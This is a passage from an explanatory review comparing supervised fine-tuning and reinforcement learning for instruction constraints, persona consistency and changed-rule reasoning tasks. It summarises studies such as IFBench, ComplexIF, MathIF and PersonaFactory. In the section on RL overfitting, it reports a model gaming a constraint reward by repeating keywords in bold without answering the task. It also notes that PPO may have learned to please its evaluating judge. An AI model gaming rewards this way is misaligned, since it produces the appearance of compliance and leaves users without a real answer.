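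Pyatkin and colleagues got much larger gains with RL when they trained on a wider range of constraints. They wrote 29 more constraint types for training, none of which appear in IFBench, combined them with the IFEval types and put several constraints in each prompt. The IFBench score of an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Their data and starting model differed from those of Zheng and colleagues, so the larger gain doesn't show that RL generalises better than SFT. Pyatkin and colleagues also found that a greater variety of training constraints helped, and SFT data can have that variety too.

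Good demonstrations with many constraints are hard to collect, though. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled answers from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. Depending on the model, only 6% to 26% of answers met every constraint in the prompt. Of these fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% to prompts with five. An SFT dataset made by filtering such answers would therefore consist mostly of prompts with few constraints.

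RL with verifiable rewards also overfits. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on the same kinds of constraint as in the test but with different numbers. For example, the maximum length ranged from 20 to 40 sentences in the training prompts and from 1 to 20 in the test prompts. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test range, although training on a wider range that included the test range worked about as well or better.

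A worse failure comes from the reward, which measures whether an answer meets the constraints but not whether it is any good. In one example, an RL-trained model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its profit, in at least 972 words, with certain keywords and highlighted sections. It just repeated the keywords in bold. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after RL on constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward for answer quality, most of that loss disappeared (31.6), but so did most of the gain on IFBench (30%).

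SFT offers no such shortcut if the demonstrations are good, because the model trains on answers that both solve the shop's problem and contain the keywords.

### How far recent models have come

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, tested 14 models on conversations in which the user adds constraints over several turns. The models include Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 but not the newest releases of autumn 2026. One part of the test has 1,245 conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, with one to three constraints taken from IFBench. Only the last reply is scored, and it must satisfy all the constraints. The researchers kept a conversation only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, so each task was solvable.

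The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Developers train such models in several stages with different methods, so the scores can't isolate the effect of SFT. They show that precise control remained difficult even after all this training.

These results also test the independence assumption in the arithmetic above. The average pass rate was 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. If constraints failed independently at the single-constraint rate, the pass rate would be about 11% with two and 4% with three. Failures therefore cluster, partly because the average mixes strong and weak models. The filter that removed unsolved tasks may also have removed the combinations that were hardest to satisfy together. Assuming independence overstates how much each added constraint lowers the pass rate, but the average rate with three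 constraints was still little more than a third of the rate with one.

Xu and colleagues found that models met constraints from the opening message as often as those given just before the final reply, so forgetting was not the main problem. They caution that the result may differ for much longer conversations and for keeping up a persona.

In a second part of the test, with 1,471 tasks, language models judge whether responses meet requirements such as tone or audience. The tested models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, compared with 37.5% of the individual constraints in the first part. A typical task had about seven requirements, so whole-task scores were only 53.0% to 76.5%. The choice of judge shifted a model's score by about seven points on average but barely changed the ranking.

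### When training for reasoning weakens control

SFT on one skill can weaken another. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning to reason makes a model worse at following constraints. Their test, MathIF, has 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three added constraints, such as answering without commas or in Chinese. They fine-tuned four base models on about 18,000 correct solutions from a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, each with a long chain of thought. They also trained the same base models by RL, with a reward for correct answers.

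| Base model | Before training | After SFT | After RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.9% |

SFT lowered adherence on all four models, but only one of the declines is large. Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint on 67 problems before SFT and on 33 after. The other three models each did so on six to nine fewer problems, which could easily be chance. All four were poor at following constraints to begin with, since none had received instruction training. RL also lowered adherence on every model, although by less than SFT on three of the four, so the decline isn't specific to imitation. Neither method's data or rewards covered constraint following, so neither gave the models an incentive to keep the skill.

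Fu and colleagues suspect that long chains of thought contribute to poor adherence because they put more text between the constraint and the final answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's adherence score from 43.8% to 59.3%, but reduced the share of problems it solved from 70.0% to 63.8%. Adherence was also lower in answers with longer reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because adherence was lower on harder problems, which probably require longer reasoning.

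Reasoning can also help a model follow constraints. When Xu and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.5 27B, its pass rate on the program-checked part of ComplexIF rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. A model can use the extra text to plan around the constraints and check a draft. The two results are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on what the model learned to do in its chain of thought. Fu and colleagues trained on solutions that were checked only for a correct answer. A developer who wants both skills from SFT could include demonstrations in which the reasoning deals with the constraints as well as the problem, though Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

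### A task that suits imitation

In one experiment, SFT succeeded almost completely but preference optimisation failed. Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, tried to get a model to describe workers without gender stereotypes by combining two kinds of trait. The model had to complete a sentence such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words, using at least one of ten "agentic" words (such as "confident" or "ambitious") and at least one of ten "communal" words (such as "caring" or "loyal"). The prompt didn't mention the two lists, so the model had to learn the requirement from training.

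Mahesh trained Llama-3.1 8B Instruct three times with SFT and three times with DPO. For SFT, a program filled 18 sentence templates with words from the lists to make 750 demonstrations, each containing both kinds of word. DPO used 750 pairs in which the preferred sentence contained both kinds and the rejected one did not.

| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of word | 99.87% | 4.51% |
| Only an agentic word | 0.01% | 18.36% |
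| Only a communal word | 0.10% | 10.85% |
| Neither | 0.03% | 66.29% |

The SFT model failed on only 20 of 15,000 sentences. It also used all 100 possible pairs of agentic and communal words, and used each word about equally often. A third method, tested on the smaller GPT-2 Large, blocks any output that breaks the rule during generation. This guaranteed a 100% success rate, but the method produced only 13 of the pairs.

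DPO can teach a model something about meeting several constraints at once. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an SFT model with DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer met up to five constraints together and the rejected answer broke at least one of them. This raised IFEval from 72.8% to 76.9% and IFBench from 20.7% to 25.2%. RL on the same prompts did better, reaching 85.8% and 28.6%. Mahesh concludes that preference learning can't teach a model to satisfy two requirements at once, because a preference only ranks one answer above another, but the DPO gains show that this goes too far.

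More likely, training widened the gap between the two answers by making the rejected one less probable. Llama may have been unlikely to write either sentence in a pair, so this would not have produced sentences with both kinds of word. Mahesh also set the learning rate for DPO to a quarter of the rate for SFT, and ran DPO without first doing SFT on the task. Running SFT and then DPO would have been a fairer test of what preferences can add.

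Several features of the task favour imitation. Every demonstration satisfies the rule, so a model that copies the data perfectly also complies perfectly. The rule never changes, so the model doesn't have to work out from the prompt which rule applies. The model can satisfy it by filling two slots in a short template, without counting or planning. The scoring also uses the same 20 words that fill the training templates.

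A model that had only learned to put random words from the lists into the templates would also produce varied word pairs, so the variety doesn't establish Mahesh's interpretation that the model learned how to combine traits instead of memorising sentences. Five of the 20 occupations were absent from training, but Mahesh reports no separate score for them and no test with synonyms outside the lists.

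The experiment is still useful to developers with a fixed rule. The museum's requirement that every reply be three sentences long is more like the two-word task than IFBench, because the rule is the same for every visitor. A developer who can produce clean demonstrations of such a rule has good reason to try SFT first. The case for SFT alone is weaker when users make up their own constraints.

### Constraints on every example

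An average compliance rate can hide a failure that always affects the same people. A model that complies 95% of the time may fail occasionally on every kind of request, or it may handle 19 of 20 equally common kinds perfectly and always fail on the other. The SFT loss is also an average, so small improvements on common kinds of prompt can outweigh a large error on a rare kind.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) proposes fine-tuning with a separate constraint for each training example. Training minimises an average objective, but a second quantity, ℓ_i, must stay below a tolerance ε on every example i. In the paper's safety task, the objective keeps the model close to a helpful reference model, and the constraints set a minimum probability of refusal for each harmful prompt and a maximum for each harmless one.

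To enforce the limits, the method gives each example its own multiplier λ_i, which rises while the example breaks its limit and falls when there is room to spare. Training then pushes on ℓ_i with a strength of

max(0, λ_i + 2α × (ℓ_i − ε))

where α is a fixed positive number. Take α = 1 and an example that exceeds its limit by 0.5. With λ_i at 0 the strength is 1. If the violation persists until λ_i has risen to 2, the strength is 3. An example that stays within its limit and has a multiplier of zero gets no push at all. A method that constrains only the average has one multiplier for the whole dataset, so it can't single out the stubborn cases.

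Some examples may be mislabelled or have limits that can't be met together with the rest. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the method loosen individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the loosening. One large exception is penalised more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, and the developer chooses how heavily to penalise exceptions.

They tested the method on small language models in three tasks: refusing harmful requests, deciding when to call a software tool, and ranking passages by relevance with a preference for short ones. They report fewer severe violations, with performance largely unchanged. None of these tasks involves counting words or keeping to a format, so the method remains untested on the constraints in IFBench.

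Training with explicit constraints could in principle address the lamplighter's three-sentence limit. A developer could require the stop marker to have a probability of at least 0.99 after the third sentence of every demonstration, and training would keep raising the probability wherever it fell short. But this requirement would apply only to the training examples, and only after the demonstrations' own text. The model could still write a fourth sentence if a visitor asked an unusual question or if it worded the third sentence differently from the demonstration.

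## Training experiments on style and persona

The lamplighter's gruffness shows in nearly every line of the demonstrations, while the stop marker after his third sentence occurs only once in each. A set of 10,000 demonstrations from one source repeats the same habits of tone and layout 10,000 times, but may mention a given fact about gas lamps only once. This repetition probably explains much of why SFT teaches surface style so easily. Staying in character through a long conversation is harder, and the evidence on how well SFT teaches it is mixed.

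### Models trained to copy ChatGPT

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results nearly as good as ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

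The students had certainly learned to write like ChatGPT:

| | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

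The last column compares ChatGPT with itself, which gives a rough ceiling. Most of the change came with the first 20 million tokens.

The students scored no better than their base models on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes scored worse, however many conversations they trained on. The crowd workers' ratings also levelled off as the data grew. When asked to explain how one RL method improves on another, the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but Gudibande and colleagues judged its answer completely inaccurate.

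Part of the measured decline may be an effect of style. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17% to 10% after training on the conversations. The test accepts only exact matches with a reference answer, so a model that gives the right name in a chatty sentence can lose the point. Training on 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs like those in the test raised the same model's score to 22%. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying ChatGPT on one task is far more feasible than copying it broadly. Some of the gains on Natural Questions, however, may come from learning to answer in a few words.

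The students also learned ChatGPT's caution. On RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues a given opening with toxic text, their outputs became less toxic as the amount of imitation data grew. Gudibande and colleagues attribute this to the students learning to decline as ChatGPT does. No demonstration labelled toxic text as bad, so the change came only from imitating ChatGPT's manner.

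### Whether fine-tuning teaches only style

Also in 2023, Zhou and colleagues published LIMA, a set of just 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations. They argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it what format and style to use in its answers.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, examined this idea token by token, using LIMA and several larger datasets. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer up to that point, and checked how it ranked the fine-tuned model's next token. If the base model ranked that token first, fine-tuning had not changed the choice. If it ranked the token below third, they counted the token as shifted.

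The result depended on how many weights training could change. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. After LoRA, the models mostly wrote what the base model would have written from the same point. The words that changed were mainly those that open a sentence or set its tone, such as "However" and "typically". After full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, tokens of every kind shifted. Ghosh and colleagues use the name SFT only for full fine-tuning, but both kinds minimise the SFT loss, so the loss cannot explain why LoRA changed mainly style. Both kinds of training also used the same learning rate. Developers usually use a higher one for LoRA, so the LoRA models may have learned less.

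A few shifted tokens can still change an answer a great deal. Once an answer opens as a refusal or a numbered list, the base model will often continue it in the same way, so the later tokens count as unshifted even if the base model would hardly ever have produced that opening.

Full fine-tuning changed more than style, but the changes were not improvements. Llama 2 models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher on factual accuracy and usefulness than the same models after full fine-tuning on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the fully fine-tuned models borrowing from their training data, which contained about 81% of the words that began with a shifted token. This is weak evidence by itself, because any large dataset contains most common words.

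The claim that fine-tuning teaches *only* style is therefore too strong. SFT on the HIR-16K prompts made a small student model much better at following instructions, which can include non-stylistic requirements such as a word limit or a list of required words. The narrower claim that a modest set of broad demonstrations teaches style quickly and adds little knowledge has held up better.

### The teacher's default style

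A student model that learns style easily may learn its teacher's habits and then use them with every user. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) provide evidence of this in *PersonaFactory*. They rewrote user messages from existing chats in the voices of invented people who differed in formality, punctuation, typing errors and use of emoji. A model then wrote new replies.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on three versions of 100,000 conversations. The users' messages were identical in all three, and the versions differed only in what the model writing the replies was told about the user or the style to use. The training examples left that information out.

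| What the teacher knew | Student's median reply | Student's replies with headings | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the messages | 497 words | 71.5% | 0.187 |
| The user's persona | 195 words | 12.9% | 0.293 |
| The persona and a response style | 210 words | 8.2% | 0.313 |

Style diversity is the average distance between a student's replies to one request in 12 different users' voices, using a measure meant to ignore content.

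Without guidance, the teacher wrote long, heavily formatted replies, and the student trained on them used headings in almost three-quarters of its own. A second student, whose teacher was given the persona, used headings in 13%. Both students trained on the same user messages with the same loss, so the difference came from the teachers' demonstrations. It's less clear that users would care. A model acting as judge preferred the second student in 57% of comparisons, but in only 49% after a correction for length, so its advantage seems to come from shorter replies.

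SFT can also teach a model to vary its style with the user. In a separate experiment, Doan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Apertus, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 80,000 original conversations and another on the rewritten conversations with matching replies. They sent both models 300 requests in 12 voices. The model trained on the rewritten conversations followed the users' formality more closely (a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.38) and mirrored their emoji more (0.39, compared with 0.13). The content of its replies stayed as stable as the other model's.

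The student models in these experiments adapted to how a user writes, which is different from following an explicit request to sound like a lamplighter. But SFT can teach a model to vary its style if the demonstrations pair different styles with cues in the prompt.

### Style together with other instructions

The museum wants each reply to be in the lamplighter's voice and three sentences long. A model that has learned to do each separately may still fail to do both when they conflict, for example if gruff old men in its training data tend to ramble.

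Doan and colleagues measured such a conflict in 200 conversations, each with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that set a checkable rule: at most three sentences, a numbered list, fewer than 80 words, or no special formatting. Replies followed the rule 86% of the time without an added style, but only 58% of the time with a style description below the system prompt. Moving the system prompt to the end, as an explicit override, raised compliance only to 66%.

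These figures come from a prompted model writing training data. They do not measure the effect of SFT, because no student had trained on the replies. But if a developer used the replies with 58% compliance as demonstrations, 42% of them would break the accompanying rule, and a student that matched the frequencies in its data would learn to break it about as often. Doan and colleagues avoided this by not adding style to conversations that had a system prompt.

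A developer who needs both could instead sample several replies and keep those that pass a check. At a pass rate of 58%, getting one passing reply would take about 1.7 samples on average, although some prompts might fail every time. The style needs checking too. In a trial of 1,000 conversations, a judge model recognised the requested style in 71% of replies when the prompt described it, and in 19% when it did not.

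In the same trial, the conflict did not appear when users gave explicit instructions on format or length in later messages. Doan and colleagues found that replies followed 86.4% of these instructions with an added style and 86.1% without one. Here the prompt ranked the user's instructions above the style, and the style did not compete with a separate system prompt.

Their Apertus students provide evidence about SFT itself. These are the scores on IFEval, the test of 25 familiar constraint types, averaged over three training runs:

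| Training conversations | IFEval |
|---|---|
| Original messages and replies | 67.9% |
| Restyled messages with the original replies | 64.1% |
| Restyled messages with replies written for them | 69.7% |

Training on restyled messages lowered instruction following only when the replies had been written for differently worded messages. When the replies were written for the restyled messages, the student scored 1.8 points higher than with the original data, a difference small enough to be chance, but lost 3.1 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Demonstrations with varied styles did not make this model worse at following other instructions.

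### Three ways to measure a persona

A model can fail to maintain a persona even when each of its replies is well written. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model playing a patient with depression who becomes cheerful, as if cured, after a turn or two of kind words from a therapist. Developers want simulated people for training and testing chat assistants, and a patient who recovers this quickly is not much use for either.

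Abdulhai and colleagues define three measures of consistency. All three use a judge model J, which returns 1 if two pieces of text are consistent and 0 otherwise. T is the number of replies the character gives in the conversation.

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each reply with the persona in the prompt:

prompt-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(persona, reply t)

If the lamplighter's persona makes him a widower and one of his ten replies mentions his wife waiting at home, the score is 0.9.

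Line-to-line consistency compares each reply after the first with everything the character has said before:

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ min J(reply i, reply t), with the minimum over all earlier replies i

Because of the minimum, a reply that contradicts any earlier reply scores zero. Suppose the persona doesn't mention siblings, and the lamplighter talks about his brother in his second reply but calls himself an only child in his seventh. Both replies fit the persona, but the seventh contradicts the second, so the overall score is 8/9, or 0.89.

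Question-and-answer consistency uses K questions about the persona, such as what the lamplighter thinks of electric light. A reference answer comes from the persona, and after every reply the judge model compares it with the answer that the conversation so far implies:

Q&A = (1/(T × K)) × Σ Σ J(reference answer k, implied answer k after reply t)

This can detect a change of attitude that no single reply makes obvious.

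Line-to-line consistency can be high even when replies don't fit the persona. With two of the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested, it rose in longer conversations while prompt-to-line consistency fell. They suggest that out-of-character replies tend to agree with one another. For example, a patient who is cheerful from his first reply onward can contradict the persona every time while remaining consistent with himself. The researchers therefore used prompt-to-line consistency for training and for their main results.

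### SFT and RL in three roles

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for each of three roles: a partner for casual conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient talking to a therapist. Three small prompted models wrote the SFT data, about 39,000 lines of dialogue. The researchers then trained the SFT model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL method that limits how much each update can change the model, and rewarded every reply that the judge found consistent with the persona.

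The table gives prompt-to-line consistency as a percentage, overall and by the number of utterances in the conversation.

| Role and method | Overall | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner, prompting only | 61.9 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 71.4 |
| Conversation partner, SFT | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |
| Conversation partner, SFT then PPO | 98.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 99.3 |
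| Student, prompting only | 82.4 | 84.8 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| Student, SFT | 82.6 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 90.3 | 81.7 |
| Student, SFT then PPO | 99.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Patient, prompting only | 65.7 | 73.8 | 68.0 | 63.8 | 57.1 |
| Patient, SFT | 56.1 | 67.3 | 57.3 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Patient, SFT then PPO | 90.4 | 95.3 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 |

Abdulhai and colleagues write that SFT does well at first but deteriorates in longer conversations. Their results support this only for the patient role. Even there, SFT lost 15 points between 10 and 60 utterances, about as much as prompting alone (17), while PPO lost 8. The SFT patient's main problem was that it was already out of character in a third of its replies in the shortest conversations.

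With 40 test conversations per method, or about 10 at each length, small differences mean little, but the gaps between SFT and PPO in the student and patient roles are too large to dismiss. SFT's scores for staying in character in these two roles also varied widely between conversations, with a standard deviation of about 30 points.

The demonstrations may explain much of SFT's poor result in the patient role. The three models that wrote them scored 66%, 67% and 86% in this role, so many of the lines used for SFT were out of character. Larger models might not have written better ones, since Llama-3.1-70B scored 64% as the patient and Qwen3-32B only 46%. SFT on only the lines that the judge had accepted would have been a helpful control, because it would separate the effect of bad demonstrations from the effect of the loss.

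But copying the data can't be the whole explanation, because as a conversation partner the SFT model scored higher than all three models whose dialogue it had learned from (they scored 62%, 87% and 96%). One possible reason is that it became blander. Abdulhai and colleagues noticed that Mistral, the most consistent of the three, wrote less varied dialogue than Llama, and a model that says little of substance seldom contradicts its persona.

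The judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, supplied both PPO's reward and the scores in the table, so PPO, unlike SFT, was trained directly on the measure used to evaluate it. Some of the gap between the two may therefore reflect PPO learning to produce what this judge scores highly. Before training, the judge's prompt-to-line verdicts agreed reasonably well with people's, at 75% to 90% depending on the role. Abdulhai and colleagues also report that people's ratings of the PPO model's conversations support the improvement, but that check didn't compare PPO with SFT.

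In one sample conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues, Henry, a construction manager, hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks that talking about them is a waste of time. After several patient questions, he admits that he is afraid of being exposed as less capable than he pretends. The judge marked this as out of character, though a therapist might call it progress. The researchers acknowledge that their measure treats identity as fixed and may penalise justified changes. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the PPO patient's conversations at only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. Without the same ratings for the SFT patient, it's impossible to say whether PPO caused the low scores.

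### Training against contradictions

Shea and Yu (2023) offer an older explanation for why SFT models contradict their personas. In *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that supervised training encourages replies that fit the persona but never penalises replies that contradict it. If the persona is a lamplighter with no children, good demonstrations may never mention a daughter, so nothing in the loss directly discourages the model from inventing one.

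Shea and Yu worked with BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that had already gone through SFT on persona dialogues. Its loss on replies that contradicted the persona was nearly the same as on replies that fit it, so the contradictory replies were nearly as likely under the model. Shea and Yu then trained it on about 42,000 existing replies, with a reward of +1 for replies that people had labelled as fitting the persona and −1 for those labelled as contradicting it. This is offline RL, because the model writes no new replies during training.

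In the version they propose, a fitting reply has the same effect as in SFT. A contradictory reply has the opposite effect, with a strength proportional to the probability the model currently gives it, so training pushes hardest against contradictions the model is likely to produce and has little effect on unlikely ones.

To test the result, they had each model rank 31 possible next replies in 542 dialogues. Ten of the 31 contradicted the persona. Ninety people also chatted with the bots, 30 with each, and rated them from 1 to 5:

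| Model | Contradiction ranked first | Consistency | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 30.6% | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| With offline RL, proposed version | 20.3% | 3.97 | 3.33 |
| With offline RL, older weighting | 19.9% | 4.30 | 2.77 |

The older weighting also scales the push towards good replies by their current probability. It produced the most consistent bot but the worst conversations, and several people complained that it ignored what they said and kept talking about its persona.

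These results support the argument that an explicit penalty helps, but the RL models also had extra training on newly labelled data, and Shea and Yu did not include a model trained only on the fitting replies from that data. RL did not always help, since another baseline that used it on freshly generated replies with a different reward picked contradictions as often as the original bot (31.2%).

The three-role experiment gives another reason for caution. Abdulhai and colleagues also tried Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains on a fixed set of replies marked as desirable or undesirable, and like PPO they started it from the SFT model. KTO penalises undesirable replies, which Shea and Yu say SFT does not do. Yet it scored 97% for the conversation partner but only 59% for the student and 34% for the patient, both well below SFT. KTO's labels applied to replies in the dataset, while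 PPO's rewards applied to replies the model had just written. That may be the important difference, although the methods also differ in other ways.

### Conversations of sixty turns

If unfamiliar situations are the problem, a model should benefit from practising on its own conversations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSPD*, tried this using on-policy distillation, without a reward or a larger teacher. They noticed that a model stays in character better with a full profile of about 2,000 tokens than with a summary of about 100, so a model given the full profile can teach the same model given only the summary. The student sees the summary and writes a reply. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, sees the full profile and supplies the target probabilities for each token of that reply.

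The training loss depends on how certain the teacher is. When a few tokens hold most of the probability, as in a catchphrase, the loss relies mainly on reverse KL, which favours close imitation. When many continuations would do, as in small talk, it relies mainly on forward KL, which preserves variety. The loss also includes an ordinary SFT term. GPT-5.1 removes conversations in which the student breaks character badly.

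Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on characters from novels and measured prompt-to-line consistency as conversations grew:

| Training | 10 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| RL with consistency rewards | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Self-distillation (OSPD) | 88.2 | 83.0 |

If these scores are the percentage of replies in character, the SFT model made about 1.8 out-of-character replies in 10 turns and 24 in 60, which is 13 times as many in a conversation six times as long. The factor would be six if mistakes were independent and occurred at a constant rate, and 36 in the worst case, where they grow quadratically. Errors therefore built on one another after SFT, though far less than in the worst case. For self-distillation the factor is between eight and nine.

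The comparison was not quite fair to SFT, because the SFT model was trained with full profiles in its prompts but then had to work from summaries, which the self-distilled model was trained to do. With the summary, the SFT model kept 71% of its full-profile performance, while the self-distilled model kept 86%. This mismatch could account for much of the SFT model's lower score at 10 turns. It less obviously explains why the score fell so steeply afterwards, since the summary is just as short at turn 60. Longer conversations might require more details that the summary leaves out.

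On CharacterBench, which rates role-playing from 1 to 5, self-distillation averaged 3.51 and SFT 3.00. A version using only reverse KL scored 3.38, so about three-quarters of the advantage didn't depend on switching between the two losses. Distillation from a separate 72-billion-parameter teacher, on text that the student had not written, scored 3.27. Xu and colleagues conclude that the source of the text matters more than the size of the teacher. That is plausible, but their method also trained the model on conversations of up to 40 turns, and the experiment does not separate the effect of long conversations from that of using the model's own text.

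### Prompting or RL as the baseline

How well SFT appears to train personas depends partly on the method it is compared with. In the three-role experiment, SFT beat prompting by 36 points for the conversation partner, matched it for the student and fell 10 points short for the patient. The same SFT models matched PPO, a reinforcement learning method, for the conversation partner, but scored 17 points lower for the student and 34 points lower for the patient.

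A developer deciding whether to train a prompted model needs the comparison with prompting. It was a reasonable test here because Abdulhai and colleagues reminded the prompted models of their role at every step. The comparison with PPO matters to a developer who already has an SFT model and is considering more training. Since PPO started from the SFT model, its lead measures what RL adds to SFT, not how RL would do without it. Similarly, the trained baselines in *OSPD* show that other methods beat SFT, but not whether SFT improved on the original Qwen model with a good prompt.

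For each role, Abdulhai and colleagues needed about half an hour of computing for SFT and about ten hours for PPO, which also had to run the 70-billion-parameter judge. The conversation partner is the closest comparison for a museum's lamplighter character who mostly chats about gas lamps, and in that role the extra ten hours added 0.1 points. If visitors like to talk the lamplighter out of his bad mood, the patient role is a closer comparison, and the museum should test SFT against a plain prompt before relying on it.

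## Reasoning tests with changed rules and longer tasks

When a heating tariff changes, a model that calculates bills must apply the new rule in its prompt, even if every bill in its training data used the old one. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) tested such changes with a card game and a navigation task. Its title became a common summary of how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) differ. Later experiments also found that SFT failed when the rules changed, but traced much of the failure to the demonstrations used in training.

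### A card game with a changed rule

In the card game, the player gets four cards and must use each card's number exactly once to make 24. If all face cards count as 10, a hand of king, jack, two and two can be solved by addition: 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 = 24. If the jack counts as 11 and the king as 13, adding the cards gives 13 + 11 + 2 + 2 = 28, so the player needs a different calculation, such as (13 + 11) × 2 ÷ 2 = 24. A model that writes 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the new rule also fails, because no card in the hand is now worth 10.

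Chu and colleagues trained models on hands in which jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, then tested them on hands in which these cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. Every test hand had at least one face card, and the prompt always included the current rule. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through New York. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" during training but had to choose relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

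The researchers started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images, and first gave it some SFT. From that shared starting point, they continued with either more SFT or RL (using PPO) and compared the results at equal computing cost. These are the scores under the changed rules:

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
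| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved within five attempts, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

The text navigation result is the most damaging for SFT. The starting model handled relative directions correctly about 80% of the time, and further SFT almost eliminated that ability. In one failed answer, an overfitted model turned "northwest" although the only options in the prompt were left and right.

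RL has a clear advantage, but its absolute scores are less impressive. In the card game, the RL model failed on 85% of hands, even with five attempts at each. In navigation, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete about 43% of ten-step routes if its mistakes were independent, compared with 12% for the starting model. With images, models trained with either method completed no more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule.

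Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance while keeping the rules the same. They trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones. SFT lowered the score on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7%, while RL raised it to 41.2%. For navigation, they tested on 18 routes, most in other cities. The starting model completed three, the SFT model two and the RL model 14. RL's gain is large even for such a small test, but the decline after SFT is only one route.

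The card test may also have a flaw. Chu and colleagues print two example prompts for the new rule. In both, the task description gives the face cards values of 11, 12 and 13, but the description of the output format still counts them as 10. If the actual test prompts contained the same contradiction, a model that kept to 10 was following part of its instructions. This flaw would have affected both methods on the card test, but it doesn't apply to the navigation test.

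### What RL needed from SFT

RL failed in the card game when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT. Without it, the Llama model wrote long, unstructured answers, such as a Python program to search for a solution, and the scorer couldn't extract a formula from them. RL therefore had almost no successes to reinforce. SFT on a modest number of demonstrations solved this by teaching the model the answer format. Chu and colleagues point out that RL without SFT had worked for DeepSeek, which started from a different model.

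Too much SFT also left a navigation model overfitted, with less than 1% of steps correct under the new rule, and RL then couldn't restore the lost ability. A developer who plans to use RL therefore has a reason to stop SFT once the model reliably produces answers that the scorer can read.

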